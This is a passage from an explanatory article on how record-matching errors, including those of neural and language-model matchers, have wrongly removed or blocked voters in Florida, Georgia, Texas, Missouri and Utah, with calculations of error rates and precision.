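Adding up points assumes that, among different people, agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely. This assumption fails for relatives. Twins of the same sex agree on every field in the table above and score 23, the same as two records of one person. Comparing first names as well would lower the twins' score by only about 3 points if nicknames and typing errors make first names differ in a tenth of true matches. Agreement on a home address could add 20 points because strangers rarely share one, but it can't distinguish twins who live together. Similarly, a father and son with the same name and address lose only 6 points for different birthdates and gain 20 for the address.

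First names and surnames aren't independent. Two different people who share a first name are more likely to share a surname too, because names vary by ethnicity (Resnick, 2017). Splink's example is "Mohammed Khan", a fairly common full name even where neither part is common.

Treating first names and surnames as independent can greatly overstate the evidence for a match. Suppose one person in 500 is called Mohammed and one in 1,000 is called Khan, and that everyone with either name belongs to a minority that makes up 5 percent of the population. Software that treats the names as independent calculates that one person in 500,000 is called Mohammed Khan. If the names are independent within the minority, the true figure is one in 25,000, so the software overstates the evidence twentyfold. Counting how often full names occur corrects this, and Splink supports doing so.

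Fellegi and Sunter knew that the weights could not be read as probabilities if the compared fields were dependent. They still believed that matching would be "quite robust" if the files held enough identifying information. That may be true when the weights only rank pairs for a clerk to review. It is less reassuring when an office acts automatically at 99 percent, because that threshold depends on the probabilities being accurate.

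#### One threshold for everyone

A system can also have different error rates for different groups at the same threshold. Moslemi and Milani (2024), in *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration*, compared a neural matcher's performance on publication records with female authors and on all other records. A common measure of how well scores separate matches from non-matches, averaged over all thresholds, was almost the same for both groups, at 93.3 and 93.9 percent. At middling thresholds, however, the matcher found noticeably different shares of the two groups' true matches. An office therefore has to test for bias at the threshold it uses, and again whenever it changes the threshold.

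### Neural networks and language models

Newer matchers use a neural network instead of calculating *m* and *u*. Developers write each pair of records out as text and train the network on pairs that people have labeled. The network then produces a score between 0 and 1. With a large language model, developers can skip the training, put both records in a prompt and ask whether they refer to the same person.

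These methods can be much more accurate than hand-built rules. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 labeled pairs from sanctions lists and related sources. They tested models on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of true matches found. A rule-based matcher scored 91.3 percent, and the best language model, GPT-4o, scored 99.0. In one error, the rule-based matcher gave a score of 0.98 to two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, although they had different national ID numbers and different fathers.

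The benchmark differs greatly from a search for disqualified voters. True matches make up 77 percent of its pairs, so a program that always answered "same" would get an F1 of 87 percent. A third of the pairs follow automatically from other matches, and all of these are true matches. GPT-4o's precision was 98.8 percent, but Smith and colleagues' error counts imply that it wrongly joined about 4 percent of the pairs of different entities. With the same error rates on a list where only 1 pair in 100 was a true match, its precision would be about 20 percent. Its false positive rate might be lower on an ordinary list, because the benchmark's non-matching pairs are mostly look-alikes, but look-alikes are also the pairs that a matcher is given in a voter search.

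Even a perfectly calibrated score would need adjusting where the share of pairs that match differs from the benchmark's. Elkan showed how to do this, provided that matches look the same in both places and so do non-matches. With this method, a score of 99 percent on the benchmark becomes 23 percent where 1 pair in 100 is a match.

A prompt's instructions can also act as a threshold. The standard prompt in this test told the models to answer "same" unless they found proof of a difference, and not to treat missing information as a difference. That makes some sense for merging sanctions records, which are often incomplete. But under the same instruction, a model given only a name and birthdate for Robert Hayes and for the prisoner would have to answer "same". A more capable model can't fix this, because nothing in the two records distinguishes the men.

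#### Calibration and name origins

Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, measured how well RoBERTa, an older language model, was calibrated when matching records of products, publications, music and companies. The model was slightly overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points. Temperature scaling, which uses one fitted constant to make all the model's scores less extreme, reduced the gap by up to 24 percent. An average gap of 5 points may be harmless when the threshold is 50 percent, but it could make the score useless when the threshold is 99 percent. The study included no lists of people, so an election office can't use its results to estimate how overconfident a matcher would be on a voter roll.

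A model's threshold can also be wrong for one script and closer to right for another. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, asked models whether pairs of names belonged to the same person. Many of the true pairs matched a well-known name with an alias or birth name, which made the task hard in any script. With questions in Marathi, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35 percent of the true pairs in Latin script but only 8.5 percent in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. It almost never matched two different people. By contrast, Gemma-2-2b, another small model, wrongly matched about three-quarters of the pairs of different people whose names were in Devanagari.

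Much of Qwen's problem was a misplaced threshold. When Gopal and colleagues added a single constant to its score, the share of true pairs it recognized in Devanagari rose from 6 to 81 percent on held-out names, while the share of pairs of different people it wrongly matched rose from 1 to 5 percent. Both models are small and from earlier generations, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones. Still, they show that an office can't assume a threshold tuned on English names will suit names in another script.

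Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, ran a test closer to real screening. He created 12,200 synthetic bank customers, including 1,200 people on the British and EU sanctions lists. A conventional name search raised alerts, and three language models then decided whether to dismiss each alert or send it to an investigator. A rule that cleared only customers with a conflicting birthdate sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to an investigator. The models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 per 1,000, mainly because they could distinguish a different surname from a variant spelling of the same surname.

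The models also dismissed 1.5 to 2.2 percent of the listed people who had raised an alert. They had passed a safety test against the rule that Huyut had registered in advance, but he then found that 21 of the synthetic customers had faulty birthdates. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed the test. One model mostly treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, another often took typing errors for different names, and the third usually assessed the evidence correctly but dismissed the alert anyway. Huyut suggests that a rule compare the dates and a model judge only the names, though he hasn't tested this combination.

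The largest gap between name origins arose in the initial search, before any language model processed a record. That search found every listed person whose name appeared exactly as on the list, but only 69 percent of those whose Arabic-origin names had Turkish spellings. In sanctions screening, such misses let listed people through. In a check that treats a missing match as suspicious, the same misses would flag innocent people because of how a clerk had spelled their names.

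The thresholds in the two sanctions studies also serve a different purpose. A bank that misses a listed person breaks the law, while a false alert at this stage usually means more work for an investigator, so it makes sense for the bank to send doubtful cases forward. An election office that copied the bank's threshold but cancelled registrations automatically would be using a rule designed for false alerts that do little harm, even though its own false alerts could prevent someone from voting.

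## How did matching rules remove voters in Florida and block them in Georgia?

Before the 2000 presidential election, Florida officials chose a loose rule for matching voters with felons because they expected county staff to remove the false matches. Some counties then cancelled the registrations of people who hadn't answered a letter.

Florida's search for ineligible voters grew out of Miami's 1997 mayoral election. The main abuse involved absentee ballots, but felons also voted, and some votes were cast in the names of dead people. In 1998 the legislature ordered the state's Division of Elections to hire a private company to compare the voter roll with other databases. At the time, a person convicted of a felony in Florida lost the vote for life unless the governor and members of the cabinet restored it.

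The first contractor's list went to the counties in August 1998 and was full of errors. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Voting Irregularities in Florida During the 2000 Presidential Election*, Ethel Baxter, who ran the division, sent the county election supervisors four memos about the list that month. She told them to check the names and to let a person vote if there was reasonable doubt. The commission found no record of a similar warning before the 2000 election. By then the division had a new contractor, Database Technologies (DBT), which it paid $3,221,800.

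### A wide net

George Bruder, a DBT vice president, testified that the company had recommended an exact match on first and middle names. The division instead accepted those names in either order, so Deborah Ann matched Ann Deborah. It also accepted nicknames and similar surnames. Bruder recalled that leaders of the supervisors' association had asked in early 1999 for matches as exact as possible.

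Bruder had an interest in blaming the state, but emails from March 1999 support his account. DBT's project manager, Marlene Thorogood, warned Emmett Mitchell, a lawyer for the division, that the programming "may supply you with false positives". The Nation's *How the GOP Gamed the System in Florida* quotes Mitchell's answer: "we want to capture more names that possibly aren't matches". He wrote that the county supervisors could make the final decision.

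Accounts of the purge disagree about how similar the surnames had to be. Bruder told the commission that the state required a 90 percent match, while the Los Angeles Times' *Florida Net Too Wide in Purge of Voter Rolls* gives 80 percent. The two numbers are probably from different years. James Lee, a company spokesman, told The Nation that at first 90 percent of the letters in a name had to match, and that the state had the company loosen this to 80 percent the next year, for the 2000 list. Berman (2015), in *How the 2000 Election in Florida Led to a New Wave*, gives 70 percent but doesn't explain where that number comes from.

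If the software simply counted matching letters, a 90 percent rule would require an exact match for any surname shorter than ten letters, because one wrong letter in nine leaves only 89 percent. An 80 percent rule would allow one wrong letter in a surname of five. Berman describes how a poll worker in Tampa turned away Willie Steen, a Navy veteran, as a felon in front of Steen's ten-year-old son. The felon was Willie O'Steen, who had committed his crime while Steen was serving in the Persian Gulf. Their surnames share five of six letters, or 83 percent, so by that count they would match under the 80 percent rule but not the 90 percent rule. DBT's actual formula may have been more complicated.

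Birthdates did not have to match exactly either. When the Reverend Willie D. Whiting went to vote in Tallahassee, the county election office told him he had a felony conviction. The conviction belonged to Willie J. Whiting, who was born two days later. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, the office let the Reverend vote after he threatened to call a lawyer.

DBT tested its method by checking 6,760 randomly selected records by hand. It found five errors and reported 99.9 percent confidence. According to the commission, the test looked for duplicate, dead or felon voters whom the method had failed to identify. The company blamed the errors on hyphenated surnames and badly formatted first names, which typically cause missed matches. Such a test gives almost no information about how many people were wrongly listed.

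Mitchell later defended the loose rule to The Nation by saying that, just as some people might have wrongly lost their registrations, others had wrongly voted. This defense treats the two errors as equally bad, which is a ratio of one in the least-cost formula, and assumes that one person's illegal vote makes up for another person's lost vote.

### Bad records and a bad legal rule

Many people were on the list for reasons unrelated to their names. In the spring of 2000, DBT used a file of about 8,000 Texans who had committed misdemeanors and treated them as felons, although a misdemeanor doesn't take away the right to vote. After the company found the mistake in May, the number of supposed felons fell from 65,776 to 57,746. Clay Roberts, who had succeeded Baxter, said nobody lost a registration because of the mistake. Two Florida legislators said the correction came too late for the counties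 and many of these voters found out on Election Day. According to the commission, county supervisors had already sent many of them notices of removal.

For some voters, the state's reading of the law was a larger problem. Most states restore voting rights automatically after a sentence, and two Florida appeals courts had held, in cases about gun permits, that a person who arrives in Florida with restored civil rights keeps them. Mitchell nevertheless told DBT that felons from states without a clemency board had to apply for clemency in Florida. *Wronged voters still need a right* (St. John, 2004) reports that the 2000 list included 1,451 people from states with automatic restoration. One of them, James Bors, had committed a felony in Illinois more than twenty years before. The matching software had identified him correctly, but he was still entitled to vote. In February 2001, three months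 after the election, Florida's clemency office told the counties to accept such voters.

Both kinds of error could affect the same person. Michael Jones, a 19-year-old from near Tampa, was on the list because of a felony conviction in Ohio. The Los Angeles Times found that the conviction belonged to a different Michael Jones, and that Ohio would have restored even that man's right to vote.

### Sixty-seven ways to use a list

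Florida law left it to the supervisor in each of the 67 counties to verify the names but did not say how. In Leon County, Ion Sancho's staff checked 694 names one by one and could confirm only 34 as felons. Some of the other 660 may also have been felons, because Sancho wanted agreement on several identifiers and some records may have lacked them. He did not remove anyone on the basis of an unconfirmed match.

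Theresa LePore in Palm Beach County spot-checked the list, found too many errors and ignored it. Broward County had written to people on an earlier list, and because of their replies its supervisor decided not to use DBT's lists. About twenty counties ignored the state's instructions altogether, according to *Bill Nelson compares Rick Scott's voter purge with a 2000 attempt* (Sanders, 2012).

Miami-Dade, the largest county, sent certified letters to 7,150 people. *Felon Follies* (Kissell, 2002) reports that 1,277 responded and got a hearing, and that 469 of those, or 37 percent, either had no felony conviction or had regained their rights. The county removed the people who did not respond. The error rate among them was probably lower, because someone who has never committed a felony has more reason to answer such a letter than someone who has. Even so, David Leahy, the supervisor, testified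 that he knew the list was inaccurate and worried that he was removing people who were not felons.

Hillsborough County followed the same procedure and removed about 2,300 of just over 3,000 people. Its supervisor, Pam Iorio, said afterwards that ignoring the list might have been the best choice. An eligible voter's chance of staying on the roll therefore depended partly on which county they lived in. Mitchell had counted on the supervisors to catch the mistakes, but they had no common procedure, and several said that they lacked the staff or training to investigate criminal records. (How well reviewers catch such errors in general is a separate question, taken up later.)

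### How many of the names were wrong?

Estimates of the errors run from about 1,100 to more than 90,000, largely because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 1,100 | Eligible voters who lost their registrations and whom the *Palm Beach Post* could identify in 2001 |
| 2,430 of 4,847 | People who appealed and turned out to have no felony conviction in Florida |
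| 12,023 | Names that dropped off the felon list when the company reran it under stricter rules |
| More than 25 percent | Estimated share of the 2000 felon list that was there in error |
| 70,000 of 94,282 | Names on the combined lists that an expert for the plaintiffs considered wrong |
| 91,719 of 94,282 | Names that no longer matched a felon when the company required more exact agreement, including a full Social Security number |

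The lowest figure counts removals, whether or not the person tried to vote, though people often take it for the number of voters turned away at the polls. Sanders breaks it down into at least 108 people whom officials cleared after the election and 996 with convictions in other states. The 996 were removed because of Florida's mistaken legal rule, and they make up nine-tenths of the figure, so it is a poor measure of how often the software confused two people.

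The highest error figure, 97 percent, comes from a lawsuit that the civil rights group NAACP brought in 2001. Under a settlement the following year, ChoicePoint, which had merged with DBT, ran the names again with stricter criteria, and only 2,563 of 94,282 still matched. The 97 percent figure overstates the error rate because, as Kissell points out, Florida didn't routinely ask voters for their Social Security numbers. Where a number was missing, a real felon would drop off the list just as an innocent namesake would. The 2,563 are therefore the matches with the strongest evidence, and the number of true matches must have been higher.

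The expert's estimate of 70,000, or 74 percent, is harder to judge. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told Kissell that the expert was prepared to give this figure at the trial. The last defendants settled just before it began, so the state's lawyers never questioned the method in court.

Guy Stuart of Harvard made the most careful study of the 2000 felon list. His paper, *Databases, Felons, and Voting* (2002), concluded that probably more than 25 percent of the names on the list were errors. Two other figures are similar. If the 12,023 names came from the 2000 list, as Berman reports, they were 21 percent of it. In Hillsborough, officials eventually decided that 533 people had been wrongly listed, or about 18 percent of the names the county received. It seems likely, then, that about a fifth or more of the 2000 list was wrong, which would be at least 11,000 or 12,000 people.

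Black voters were 11 percent of Florida's registered voters but 44 percent of the list. Differences in conviction rates could explain much of that gap, but not Stuart's finding that more Black voters than white or Latino voters were on the list by mistake. He also found that Democratic supervisors were less likely than Republican supervisors to use the list.

Even with a reliable error rate for the list, we would not know how many eligible people lost the chance to vote. The supervisors didn't have to tell the state whom they removed. Some people on the list lived in counties that ignored it, and others appealed in time. Polling places had no record of voters who stayed home after getting a letter. In 2002 a state spokesman suggested that talk of thousands of victims was overblown, because only two wrongly removed people had come forward during the lawsuit. That is weak evidence that there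 were few victims, since few people would join a lawsuit over a removal they didn't know about.

Some claims on the other side are also too strong. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Edward Hailes, acting general counsel of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, estimated 4,752 lost votes by assuming that 44 percent of the 12,000 names belonged to Black voters and that 90 percent of those voters would have chosen Al Gore. His estimate also assumes that all 12,000 people lost their registrations and would otherwise have voted, and it leaves out those who would have voted for Bush. Wrongful removals may well have changed such a close result, but this calculation can't show that they did.

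### Florida in 2004 and Arkansas in 2016

The settlement required Florida's counties to find and restore the people they had wrongly removed. March (2004) writes in *Delay, Purge Hit Voter Rolls* that only 33 of the 67 counties had reported finishing by June 2004. St. John found that state officials had known about nearly 1,000 more wrongly listed voters for almost a year before they sent the names to the counties that August.

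Meanwhile the state had drawn up a new list of 47,763 possible felons. This time the first name, last name and birthdate had to agree, and the state dropped a pair if the recorded races differed. The court and several parties to the lawsuit had approved the stricter criteria. But Fessenden (2004) explains in *Florida List for Purge of Voters Proves Flawed* that the felon database had no code for Hispanic, so a felon who had registered to vote as Hispanic almost never matched. Of the nearly 48,000 people on the list, more than 22,000 were Black and only 61 were Hispanic, although Hispanic voters were about 8 percent of the roll. Requiring an identifier to agree hides true matches when two lists record it differently, and in this case it hid them for Hispanic voters.

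The stricter rule also didn't address outdated records. The ACLU of Florida noted at the time that the *Miami Herald* had found about 2,100 people on the list who had received clemency and could legally vote. The state scrapped the list in July.

Arkansas had a similar problem twelve years later, when a search sent some 2,000 names to the Pulaski County clerk. Statewide, the secretary of state sent clerks more than 50,000 names. *Voter Purges* (Brater 2018) reports that at least 4,000 of these people had no felony conviction. Of those who did have a disqualifying conviction in their past, up to 60 percent had regained the right to vote. If that upper figure is right, people with restored rights outnumbered people with no felony conviction by several to one, and better name matching would have helped very few of those with restored rights. Some clerks had already begun removing voters without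 notice.

### Georgia's exact match rule

Matching rules harmed people in Florida's felon search when their records matched someone else's too easily, and in Georgia when their own records failed to match each other.

A 2017 Georgia law required the information on a voter registration application to match the records of the state's driver services department or the Social Security Administration exactly. Officials could put an application on hold for any mismatch, including a missing hyphen or a clerk's typing error. Quartz's *The simple, troubling math of Georgia's voter registration freeze* notes that applicants had 26 months to resolve a discrepancy.

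In October 2018, a month before Georgia's election for governor, the Associated Press reported that about 53,000 voter registration applications were on hold. Nearly 70 percent were from Black applicants, while about 32 percent of the state's population was Black. Because applicants can differ from the population, the Black share of all applicants would be a better comparison. That share would also have to be nearly 70 percent for the rule to have affected Black applicants no more than others. One applicant, surnamed Appling-Nunez, said she never saw a notice of any problem, according to the Associated Press report carried by KTLA.

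The official in charge, Secretary of State Brian Kemp, was also the Republican candidate for governor. His campaign confirmed the number of pending applications. Axios' *Voter suppression concerns cloud Georgia's contested gubernatorial election* (2018) reported that a coalition of civil rights groups sued him two days after the registration deadline and asked for registration to reopen. Snopes pointed out that the 53,000 applicants could still vote on election day while their applications were pending, though many people had concluded that they could not. This makes a hold less harmful than a cancelled registration, if the applicant knows about this option. Someone who saw that their registration was pending and stayed home would still have lost their vote.

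There was good reason to doubt that a failed match meant a false application. States use a Social Security Administration check for new voters who have no driver's license. The Social Security Administration Office of the Inspector General's *Quick Evaluation Response* (2009) found that this check returned "no match" for 31 percent of queries, compared with 6 to 15 percent for similar checks for states and employers. If the voter check had matched the worst of those rates, it would have produced about half as many failed matches. The comparison is rough because the people checked may differ between programs. It also doesn't show how many of Georgia's 53,000 applications were genuine, since the 31 percent figure is national and nine years older, and Georgia checked many applicants against driver records instead. But an election office that treats every "no match" as the applicant's problem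 ignores the inspector general's conclusion that the program had not always given states accurate responses.

### Why a strict rule can do harm

A strict matching rule protects people when a match leads to a penalty, but harms them when they need a match to keep or gain a right.

| | A match removes a voter | A match is needed to register |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Flags fewer eligible voters but misses more disqualified ones | Blocks more eligible applicants but lets through fewer false ones |
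| Loose rule | Flags more eligible voters but misses fewer disqualified ones | Blocks fewer eligible applicants but lets through more false ones |

Requiring an exact surname match would have kept Willie Steen from being mistaken for Willie O'Steen. The same rule would hold up Appling-Nunez's application if a clerk left out her hyphen. A stricter rule requires closer agreement between records, but whether it is cautious toward the person depends on what happens to them when the records agree and when they don't.

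The exact rule described earlier misses about 9 percent of true matches because of typing errors. In a search for felons, this leaves about 9 percent of disqualified voters on the roll, while in a registration check it causes about 9 percent of genuine applicants to fail. If one application in 1,000 were false and the check caught every false one, about 99 percent of the applications it stopped would still be genuine.

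An office that wants to protect eligible voters should therefore require records to agree closely before it removes someone but tolerate small differences when it registers someone, even if the same software makes both comparisons. This tolerance makes a false application with nearly correct details more likely to pass. Instead of accepting or blocking a doubtful application outright, the office can register the applicant and ask for identification at the polls, or have a clerk look for an obvious typing error first.

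In 2000, Florida could treat two people as the same person even when a fifth of the letters in their surnames differed. It now has its own exact match rule for new voters. According to Florida Rising Together's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit against the rule, the state marks an application "unverified" unless the first name, last name, address, birthdate and identification number exactly match a motor vehicle or Social Security record. If 3 percent of entries in each of those five fields contained errors, about 14 percent of genuine applicants would fail. The Advancement Project, which also opposes the rule, says Black and Latino people make up more than 57 percent of the applicants held up, compared with 33 percent of Florida's registered voters.

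## How often is the federal SAVE citizenship check wrong about voters?

Florida in 2000 and Georgia in 2018 compared records badly, whereas the federal citizenship check known as SAVE usually finds the right person's record. But that record may be years out of date. In Texas, SAVE wrongly flagged only about 3 of every 100,000 voters it checked, yet at least a fifth of the people it flagged were citizens.

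U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs SAVE, the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system. The government created it in 1987 so that benefit agencies could check applicants' immigration status. Election offices could use it too, but according to *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026), they rarely did because USCIS charged for each search, accepted one person at a time and required an immigration number issued by DHS, which election offices seldom have. SAVE also did not search Social Security records, so it returned nothing about citizens born in the United States.

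### What changed in 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to federal citizenship data. Two months later USCIS (2025) announced that agencies could search by Social Security number and check many people at once. From 15 August, according to NPR's *33 million voters have been run through a Trump administration citizenship check*, agencies needed only a name, a birthdate and the last four digits of the Social Security number. Most states already hold that information for most of their voters.

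USCIS made these changes quickly. An investigation by the Texas Tribune and ProPublica quotes David Jennings, a senior USCIS official, telling activists on a video call that his team had "tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks". His superior, Brian Broderick, denied that the launch was reckless or untested. Friedman and Orey counted 101 election offices in 29 states that had signed up by the autumn of 2026, though a lawsuit had shut most states out of the expanded version between June and September.

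### One record's path through SAVE

Elena Marin, an invented voter in Texas, moved to the United States at 15 and got a Social Security number as a green card holder. She became a citizen at 26 and registered to vote the same year. The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, filed with the Supreme Court in September 2026, describes the steps her record would go through.

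The election office in Marin's state uploads a spreadsheet to SAVE with her name, birthdate and Social Security number, along with everyone else's. SAVE searches the Social Security Administration's records for her and checks whether they list her as a living citizen. If they did, the search would end there. But her record still lists her as a noncitizen because she got her number eleven years before she was naturalized.

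If SAVE has a DHS number for Marin, such as the one on her old green card, it then searches 16 more federal systems. The number can come from the state or from her Social Security record. If that search doesn't confirm her citizenship, an analyst reviews the case by hand and may look through paper files. If the analyst can't confirm it either, SAVE prompts the state either to ask her for proof or to supply more information.

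The Department of Justice stresses that a SAVE result is never a definitive finding that someone is not a citizen. It means only that the federal government couldn't confirm the person's citizenship, and the standard agreement requires the state to seek additional verification. But the voter gets a letter from the county. Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes the notice sent to Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager more than a decade ago. It gave him 30 days to prove his citizenship or lose his registration. If he lost it, he could get it back by showing the documents later.

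Marin's search is most likely to go wrong at the second step. A USCIS employee told Missouri officials that some of the most accurate citizenship data is in DHS's own files, according to emails obtained by the Texas Tribune and ProPublica. SAVE couldn't search those files without the voter's DHS number, and it couldn't always find the number. Accounts of the third step differ. The Fair Elections Center, an advocacy group, says that searches by Social Security number don't get manual review, while the government describes manual review as part of the process. Both could be right if analysts receive only the cases for which SAVE has a DHS number.

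### Old records

Mistaken identity of the kind that led to Robert Hayes losing his registration should be rare in SAVE, because a stranger would also need to share at least the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. Outdated records are the more common problem. Immigrants often get their numbers well before they become citizens, and their Social Security records may show their old status until they update them.

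USCIS told Congress that the most common errors involve two groups, which The Washington Times (2026) describes. The first is people who were born abroad as citizens and never obtained an official record of their citizenship. The second is people who came to the United States as children with green cards and later became citizens automatically through a parent. Government databases may still list people in the second group as green card holders decades later. Some people in these groups have had little reason to update their records.

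SAVE correctly matches Marin's voter registration to her outdated Social Security record, but then fails to match either one to the newer record of her naturalization.

Access to more records can help SAVE avoid errors. In December 2025, Missouri's election integrity director asked USCIS why a voter whom SAVE had identified as a noncitizen in October now appeared as a citizen. A USCIS official replied that DHS had since gained access to passport records. Those records would not help a naturalized citizen who has never applied for a passport.

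### Texas

In October 2025, Texas Secretary of State Jane Nelson announced that her office had run the state's entire list of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and identified 2,724 "potential noncitizens". At least 578 of them proved to be citizens. SAVE therefore wrongly flagged about 3 in every 100,000 voters searched, but at least 21 percent of its flags were wrong.

Precision was therefore 79 percent at best. That is much better than the 31 percent in the invented felon search, mainly because SAVE's false positive rate was about a twelfth as high.

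The average over all voters understates the risk for people born abroad. Wrongful flags fall mostly on them, because an American-born voter whom Social Security lists as a citizen clears the first step. Suppose 1 million of the 18 million voters were naturalized citizens and all 578 wrongful flags fell on them. Their risk would be about 58 in 100,000, eighteen times the average.

The true number of citizens among the 2,724 is probably higher than 578, because a flagged citizen is counted only after somebody finds proof. The Texas Department of Public Safety keeps copies of the proof of citizenship it requires from anyone who registers to vote while getting a driver's license. In December 2025, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that hundreds of the flagged voters had registered that way. Nelson's office had sent the names to the counties without checking them against those files, and it didn't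 start checking until the following spring, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

The known error rate depended heavily on how thoroughly officials checked the flagged voters. In an earlier survey by the Texas Tribune and ProPublica, 97 counties had checked the license files or written to the voters, and just over 5 percent of the people flagged had turned out to be citizens. Further checking could raise that share even if SAVE's original search stayed the same.

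Counts of SAVE's errors may miss citizens who don't respond to a request for proof of citizenship. The lawsuit over SAVE involved four naturalized citizens in Texas who had not updated their Social Security records. All four received requests for proof. Two sent it and stayed registered. The other two did not, and their registrations remained revoked when the Department of Justice described their cases in September 2026. An official who counted only people who replied as citizens would have misclassified those two as noncitizens.

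SAVE flagged 84 voters in Denton County, north of Dallas. Twelve proved that they were citizens, and another 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not. The county hadn't established the status of the other 58, so the share of flags that were wrong could be anywhere from 14 percent, if all 58 were noncitizens, to 83 percent, if all were citizens. The elections administrator, Frank Phillips, removed everyone who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed. He told reporters that his "gut feeling" was that more of them were citizens than not.

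### Missouri

Missouri began with a smaller group, about 6,000 voters whom state officials had some reason to suspect. Narrowing the search this way may not make a larger share of SAVE's flags correct, even though noncitizens should be more common in the group than on the whole roll. If the reason for suspicion is, say, an old green card record, the group will also contain many naturalized citizens, whom SAVE most often gets wrong.

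In early November 2025, USCIS told Missouri and four other states that some of the people it had flagged were citizens, and sent corrected results. Missouri then sent its counties lists based on the corrected results and told them to block the flagged voters from voting while the state verified their status. County clerks soon recognized neighbors and colleagues on the lists. The St. Louis election board did not change its voters' status, on the advice of its lawyer.

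In January the state sent revised lists and told counties to restore the voters SAVE had flagged in error. In St. Louis County, the number of flagged voters fell from 691 to 133. Among those no longer flagged was Zuzana Kocsisova, who is originally from Slovakia and became a citizen in 2019.

The figures below come from the lists and county checks that the Texas Tribune and ProPublica examined, apart from the Texas total.

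| Place | Voters flagged | Later cleared as citizens | Share of flags known to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, whole state | 2,724 | at least 578 | 21% |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11 | 11% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Moore County, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Potter County, Texas | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |

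The Missouri numbers count people dropped from the revised lists, while the Texas county numbers count people for whom officials had found proof of citizenship. This could explain part of the difference between the states, because a second search with newer data can clear a citizen who never opens the letter. Missouri's revised lists may still contain citizens, as the secretary of state's spokeswoman acknowledged. The small counties' percentages are weak evidence on their own, since one more citizen in Potter County would raise its share from 33 to 44 percent.

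### The Bipartisan Policy Center study

The broadest study so far is a report that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, released on 7 December 2026. It uses evidence from election offices and detailed data for four jurisdictions, where at least one in five flagged voters was a citizen. News From The States gives the figure as 22 percent.

The four jurisdictions in the study are not a random sample of the offices that use SAVE. Officials in places with detailed data may also check flags more carefully, which would reveal more errors and perhaps prevent more wrongful removals. The share of wrong flags would also vary with the number of naturalized citizens on a roll and the databases SAVE could search at the time. The study gives good reason to think that SAVE's errors are not limited to one state, but "one in five" is a poor prediction for any particular county.

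The one-in-five error rate in the four jurisdictions applies only to voters whom SAVE flagged, but some coverage omits this. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, writes that SAVE misidentified "at least one in five American voters as noncitizens" in those jurisdictions. One in five of Texas's voters would be 3.6 million people.

The center found that SAVE performs poorly as the "sole arbiter" of citizenship but can be valuable as an initial screen.

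### What does "98 percent accurate" mean?

USCIS reports a much better figure to Congress. In 2026 it lowered SAVE's reported accuracy from 99 to 98 percent, which critics took as a sign that the expansion had gone wrong. According to The Washington Times, the figure applies to the manual checks that analysts make after the automated search fails to confirm someone's citizenship. An error means wrongly identifying someone as a noncitizen.

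So the 98 percent describes all the manual checks, including those in which the analyst finds a naturalization record and clears the voter. The 21 percent describes only the people still flagged at the end. Suppose analysts review 1,000 cases:

| Analyst's result | Citizens | Noncitizens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship confirmed | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Citizenship not confirmed | 20 | 80 | 100 |
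| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

In a made-up set of 1,000 cases, analysts who got 980 right would be 98 percent accurate. But if 20 of the 100 people they failed to confirm as citizens were citizens, a fifth of their flags would be wrong. The example shows only that both figures can be true, since the real mix of cases could be quite different. If some searches skip manual review, as the Fair Elections Center says, the reported accuracy rate leaves out errors in those searches.

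The number can also make SAVE look far worse than it is. States had run some 60 million voters' names through the system, so if 2 percent of the results had been wrong, 1.2 million citizens would have been wrongly flagged. That is impossible, because *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026) reports that states had identified only about 10,000 potential noncitizens among some 49 million registrations, including those flagged correctly.

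The federal housing department cited a SAVE accuracy statistic to support a proposed rule. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that is also suing over SAVE, objected that the statistic had nothing to do with verifying citizenship. EPIC also cited a 2017 Government Accountability Office finding that USCIS lacked sufficient controls to ensure that agencies completed the additional checks SAVE called for.

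### How many noncitizens are there to find?

In a review that began in April 2025 and took more than a year, Utah compared over 2 million voter records with driver's license data, SAVE or both. Lieutenant Governor Henderson (2026) announced 27 confirmed noncitizens in the final report. Friedman and Orey report another 25 whom the state considered likely noncitizens. These 52 people make up about one in every 38,000 records.

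If SAVE wrongly flagged the same share of voters in Utah as in Texas, it would flag about 64 citizens by mistake, more than the 52 confirmed and likely noncitizens combined. Fewer than half of its flags would then be correct. Utah's actual rate may differ, since it depends on how many naturalized citizens are on the roll.

Henderson's office also verified that 99.72 percent of registered voters were citizens. The remaining 0.28 percent is about 5,600 people, roughly a hundred times the number of confirmed and likely noncitizens. A state that treated these unverified voters as noncitizens would therefore have been wrong about nearly all of them, unless they included many noncitizens the review missed.

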